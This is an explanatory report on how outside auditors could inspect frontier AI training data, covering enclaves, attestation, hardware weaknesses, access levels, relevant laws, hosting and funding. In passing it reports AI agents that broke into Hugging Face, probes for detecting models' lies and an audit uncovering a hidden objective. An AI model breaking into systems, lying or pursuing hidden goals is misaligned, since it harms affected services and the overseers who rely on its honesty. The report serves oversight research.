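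The 2026 evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite protected real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased safety prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. Both tests ran Google's weights on the evaluators' prompts inside an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 processor in Google's cloud. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its run, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

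Trask and colleagues report that each side was meant to inspect the other's code, or at least confirm that any hidden parts could call only harmless functions. Rewriting Gemini's software to allow this would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could check. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. The security argument for enclaves depends on the assumption that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't work together against the user. That assumption is harder to accept here because Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model under test.

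### Putting the training data inside

Neither trial involved training data. The same hardware could hold a training corpus, but attestation proves only which program ran. If the developer loaded the cleaned copy, the enclave would correctly certify that it contained no patient records.

The program inside would therefore first have to rebuild the Merkle tree from the documents it received and compare the root with the one published during training. It would also hash the model's weights and compare the result with a published hash. It would run the clinical notes query and release the counts only after these checks. The model that answers users' questions would need to have the same hash, or the audit could be about a version that nobody uses. Beers and Toner suggest that future versions of OpenMined's system could include checks against switching models.

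These comparisons would show that the corpus and the weights are the ones the developer committed to, but not that the corpus produced the weights. The developer could replay random segments of training inside the enclave, which would keep the data from the auditor but still miss small additions. It could instead do all its training in enclaves, with the chips signing a record of every batch. The developer could not then train on hidden letters without leaving a record, unless the hardware was compromised, but this would take thousands of linked processors instead of one. The Gemini team names such clusters as its next step. The 2024 trial's report warns that the timing of messages between their processors could leak information.

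An enclave slows down reading a model's internal activity more than it slows down asking the model questions. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports tests on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. An interpretability tool ran 33 to 38 per cent slower inside an enclave than outside, compared with a usual slowdown of 5 to 7 per cent. The tool makes the processors exchange many more small messages, and the enclave has to encrypt each one. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for a company that sells enclave services, but this result is unfavourable to their product. The tests measured the slowdown while the model wrote text. A feature check only requires the model to read documents, so its slowdown may differ.

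Processors without graphics hardware would be a poor substitute. *Attestable Audits* (2025) found that running benchmarks in Amazon's enclaves cost 2.2 times as much as on ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as on graphics processors.

The classifier that sorts the 4,000 documents could also run in an enclave. *Auditor in a box* proposes running an openly available language model inside one, so that both sides know exactly which model does the checking. An auditor who wants to hide what the program checks for has to load that part after the enclave starts. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, explains in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the processor needs the initial code unencrypted, but that this code can then fetch more from encrypted storage.

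### When the hardware fails

Enclaves have a long history of weaknesses and repairs. Some attacks infer secrets from timing or other side effects, and others disturb the chip until it makes a mistake. In 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the memory protection of several current designs and, in some cases, forge attestations. Another weakness, disclosed in early 2026, let the operator of a host machine interfere with programs inside some enclaves.

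Manufacturers can fix many software flaws, and an auditor can refuse to accept a chip running outdated software. Physical attacks matter more here than in most uses of enclaves, because the developer often owns the building. A bank that rents an enclave worries about a dishonest technician at the cloud company, while the auditor has to worry about the organisation that controls the machines, employs the technicians and may not want the result to come out. Putting the enclave in a data center that neither side runs would remove the easiest opportunity for a physical attack, but the corpus would have to be moved there.

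Even perfect hardware would not reveal data that influenced the model indirectly. A developer could train one model on the leaked letters, use it to generate a million synthetic clinical notes, and train a second model on those notes. The second model's Merkle tree would correctly contain no patient records, and every replay would match. The auditor should ask for the same commitments for any model that generated training text or supplied the starting weights, and follow that chain back to documents that people wrote.

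## Who could require such access, run it and pay for it?

Training records, replays and enclaves help an auditor only if the developer agrees to provide them or the law requires it to. As far as is publicly known, no leading developer has given an outside interpretability auditor access to its pretraining corpus. Most outside evaluators can query a model for only a short period, on terms the developer sets.

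### What do outsiders get now?

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks or months querying a system and largely accepts the company's statements about its training. At the second, the auditor also sees "subsets of training data". The auditor sees the whole corpus only at the third level, in an engagement that lasts several years. The fourth adds surprise inspections to catch deliberate deception. In January 2026, only the lowest level was achievable. The paper gave early 2027 as a possible date for the third, if companies and funders invested heavily.

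The second level could be enough for the clinical notes audit if the subset included the 4,000 documents and the auditor could compute the feature's activity on them. The auditor would have to choose the subset, because a developer could leave out the 100 real records.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* also sorts what a developer might disclose about training data into three levels. The lowest level is a list of topics and websites that the developer excluded from training. The middle level adds estimates of how much dangerous material got past the filters. Even the highest level offers only "controlled querying of datasets", along with a breakdown of the contents and an account of the filtering.

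Definitions of "white-box access" differ on whether it includes the training corpus. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes it, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says white-box access typically leaves it out. A contract should therefore name the corpus and list what the auditor may do with it.

Outside evaluators also have little time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but those evaluating Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week. In July 2026, outside inspection of fine-tuning data was still only a proposal. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) suggests starting with an old training run, or with the small slice of data between two model versions that behave differently.

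METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the access one developer, OpenAI, granted after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research originally had two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six. OpenAI agreed the seven questions with them and set the dates they could examine. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, not from training data. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free queries.

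OpenAI redacted non-public information and limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets. It also agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. Their report opens by stating that, except where they noted it, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. An audit of training data should include a similar agreement and statement, so that readers can judge how much the auditor was free to find and report.

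*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) objects that OpenAI decided who the investigators were and what they saw. It quotes one investigator as writing that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when it received a much more complete dataset. An auditor who saw only part of a training corpus could be just as wrong and never find out. METR has since called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

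### Which laws reach the data?

Some existing laws give regulators access to training data, but most of the laws written for AI developers require only a description of it.

| Law or bill | Who can use it | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: public summary | Anyone | A description |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | The European Commission and experts it appoints | The model, and a detailed description of the data |
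| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | National regulators | The data itself |
| GDPR | National privacy regulators | Personal data itself |
| EU Digital Services Act | Vetted researchers | Data held by very large platforms and search engines |
| California AB 2013 | Anyone | A description |
| California SB 53 | The public and state officials | Neither, only safety plans and incident reports |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US bill) | The Department of Energy | The data itself |
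| TRAIN Act (US bill) | Copyright owners | Copies of their works, or records that identify them |

The EU's public summary follows a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Developers name their main datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most text, up to the top 10 per cent. A small website containing leaked hospital letters would probably not appear on the list.

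The Commission can ask for more than the public gets, including where the data came from and how the developer filtered it. If the answers are inadequate, or if it suspects a risk on a European scale, it can evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provision on evaluations mentions the model and its source code but not its training data. The Commission could argue that its general power to request information covers part of that data, but this appears to be untested.

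The Act is stronger on high-risk systems, such as software that decides which emergency patients to treat first. National regulators can get full access to the data that the provider used to develop such a system, remotely if necessary. But a general chatbot isn't high-risk in itself, and it's unclear whether the regulator could reach a language model's original training data if a hospital supplier built its product on another company's model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

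For the clinical notes, privacy regulators may already have the most useful powers. Under the GDPR they can audit an organisation, enter its premises and demand any personal data they need for their work. If a hospital made a credible complaint, a regulator could use these powers to have the developer search the corpus and hand over the matching letters. The regulator could bring in an interpretability expert, but an independent auditor can't use these powers on its own.

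The Digital Services Act comes closest to giving outside researchers their own right of access. Since October 29, 2025, they have been able to apply to a national regulator for non-public data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. The regulator has up to 80 working days to decide whether to send the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative.

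On that timetable, an application filed on the first day might not have led to a request until late February 2026. Early enforcement concerned an easier duty in the same article, to let researchers use data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

The Act applies to a chatbot only if the Commission designates it, or part of it, as a very large platform or search engine. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold. But researchers would also have to show that a training corpus was relevant to a systemic risk, and legislators wrote the law with recommendation feeds, advertising and moderation in mind. The Act's procedure would suit audits better than its subject matter does, because someone other than the company chooses the researchers,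 and a company that refuses a request has to offer an alternative.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. A developer could answer "yes" without saying whether that meant leaked medical records or celebrity biographies. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

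SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and to say how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it does not require them to hire any. It also requires developers to report critical incidents, but defines these narrowly, mainly by death, injury and catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face break-in therefore did not trigger the reporting duty.

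The two US bills would go further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would require developers of advanced models to give training data to a federal testing program on request. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners obtain a subpoena for a developer's relevant records if they believe in good faith that the developer used their work. That would help a textbook publisher, but not a patient trying to find out whether a leaked letter was in the training data. Both bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

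In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) propose a more direct rule. Above some threshold, developers and data vendors would have to disclose their pretraining and fine-tuning datasets to a third-party evaluator. In *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) thought governments were highly unlikely to mandate public access to tools that trace a model's output to its training data. A confidential audit requires much less than public access, so their doubt only partly applies to it.

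### Can queries or computing power replace access?

If a developer refuses to open its model, an auditor might ask for more queries or more computing power instead. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues show how far these can make up for the lack of access. In those experiments, "data" means queries, not training data.

In each of three audit tasks, a small neural network called a probe acts as the auditor. The researchers vary the probe's access, from the model's final answer to the probabilities behind it and then to the model's hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. They also vary the number of queries and the size of the probe, which represents computing power. They look for combinations that give equally good audits. If, for example, 100 queries without access to hidden layers gave the same error as 40 queries with it, the 60 extra queries would make up for the lack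 of access.

One task was to estimate the fairness gap of a classifier, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average of f(x) for group 1 − average of f(x) for group 0|

where f(x) is the model's prediction for person x. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals.

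In another task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Access was decisive here, and the early layers helped most, perhaps because they still reflect which input the model received. The last task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer gave most of the benefit, while more queries and a larger probe helped modestly. When the probe was tested on kinds of lies it hadn't been trained on, a larger probe helped, but deeper access did not always help.

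The fairness and manipulation tests used small classifiers, so the trade-offs between queries and access to internals may not hold for a large language model. The results are also a lower bound on what an auditor could do, because a better-designed probe might achieve more with the same resources. Negotiators still have reason to ask what an audit is for before they argue about access. An auditor estimating bias could accept a larger query allowance, while one who suspects false answers should insist on seeing the internals.

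Auditors could not tell from queries alone whether the 4,000 clinical documents came from a hospital or a scriptwriter. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the comparison can't show how much the data contributed. The researchers say their method could be extended to other resources, such as documentation and logs.

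### Where should the audit take place?

Four kinds of host could run the audit.

| | Developer | Nonprofit | Government center | Court-style referee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak | Good, if its money comes from elsewhere | Good towards the developer, weaker towards politicians | Good, but limited to disputes |
| Security | No new copy of the corpus | Depends on a small security team | Potentially strong, but an attractive target | No copy needed |
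| Cost | Lowest, since the hardware exists | High if it needs its own hardware | High to set up, then shared between audits | Low until the parties disagree |
| Speed | Fast if the developer cooperates | Weeks or months | Slow to start | Days by contract, months in court |
| Liability | Stays with the developer | One lawsuit could ruin it | A statute can limit it | Courts usually protect their own appointees |

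Having the developer host the audit is the cheapest option, and it avoids copying a corpus that is subject to legal limits on sharing. But the developer then controls the machines and could put pressure on anyone who works for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of Boeing employees who certified parts of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of them reported undue pressure from management.

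A nonprofit has less to gain from a good result. EleutherAI was the host in the 2024 trial of remote queries, which involved only about 200,000 documents. Storing 10 billion documents, some of them possibly stolen medical records, would expose a small organisation to legal claims it couldn't afford to fight.

A government center could have legal powers and statutory protection, as the census centers do. *Frontier AI Auditing* doubts that most governments can recruit and keep enough specialists, and warns against concentrating oversight in one institution. A government's priorities can also change. According to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the US government refocused its AI testing center on national security in 2025. A center with that mandate might not spend much time checking models against hospital letters.

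The most practical arrangement would combine all four hosts, since a referee can't run an audit alone. The developer would keep the corpus on its own machines, auditors from a nonprofit or university would run the audit and keep their own logs, a public body would accredit and assign the auditors, and a referee would settle disputes within days.

### What would it cost, and who should pay?

For a model that cost $100 million to train, running a random sample of 7.5 million documents through it would cost about $25,000 in computing. Running the whole corpus through the model as far as the middle layer would cost about $17 million. The developer could save the scores for all 40,000 features in about 800 terabytes and reuse them in later audits of the same model, spreading the $17 million over several audits.

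If the developer pays an auditor of its own choosing, the auditor has a reason to please it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recounts that Enron, before it collapsed, paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Refusing fees helps, but METR still depended on OpenAI for $400,000 in credits and for the invitation to investigate. METR acknowledged that while drafting and editing its report, it was aware that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, but it says it stands by its conclusions.

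A levy would weaken that dependence. The US body that oversees company auditors gets its money from fees on public companies and brokers, and the European Commission charges very large platforms for supervising them under the Digital Services Act. AI developers could pay into a similar fund in proportion to their training costs, and the public body that runs it could choose the auditor for each case. No auditor would then lose income by reporting something that embarrassed a developer.

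### Objections

Theft is the objection developers raise most readily, and auditors have had security failures. METR (2026) describes two incidents at its own organisation. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, while attackers were probing its systems, METR accidentally exposed a query tool connected to a database of unpublished results. The database was meant to hold nothing sensitive, but staff had mistakenly included some outputs from non-public models. METR found no sign that the attackers obtained them. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, add a case involving training data, in which a contractor left open a folder listing websites for use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models.

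These cases are a good reason not to give auditors a copy of the corpus, but a weaker reason not to let them work on the developer's machines. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit in a few sentences. Limiting how much data can leave the system can protect the training data. If the system let out 10 megabytes a day, copying a 45-terabyte corpus would take about 12,000 years. A limit can't stop an auditor from remembering a supplier's name, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements and on showing each person as little as possible. The clinical notes auditor, for example, needs to know the sources of 4,000 documents but not how the developer put together the whole corpus.

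An audit also takes time from the developer's engineers, who may be preparing a release. *Expanding External Access* suggests reducing this burden with standard terms and a single contact person. Apollo Research expects inspections of fine-tuning data to cause no delay, because they can run alongside training. A feature check can only partly do so, because the developer can prepare source records and commitments early, but nobody can measure the finished model's features until training ends. For most safety questions, such as whether a model will help someone make a weapon, the same money would probably be better spent on testing the model.

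The risk of capture is harder to address. Auditors who need a developer's goodwill may soften their reports, and those who move between companies and audit firms may favor a potential employer. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before such moves and a public body that audits the auditors. Financial auditing has had similar protections since Enron, but inspectors still find careless work. While access remains voluntary, a developer can also avoid these rules by inviting an auditor who doesn't follow them.

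Interpretability researchers largely don't need confidential data to answer scientific questions, such as how features arise in models. They can study models with open training data, such as OLMo, or use public text. Confidential data is needed to investigate one company's conduct, such as whether it trained on leaked letters, because an open corpus can't show what that company used.

Better documentation would do more, since source records alone could sort all but 100 of the clinical documents. But a developer can't document a leak it hasn't noticed, and somebody has to check that the records are right. A law could require detailed source records from every large developer and let an auditor read the documents themselves when the auditor can't answer a specific question from the records, as with the last 100.
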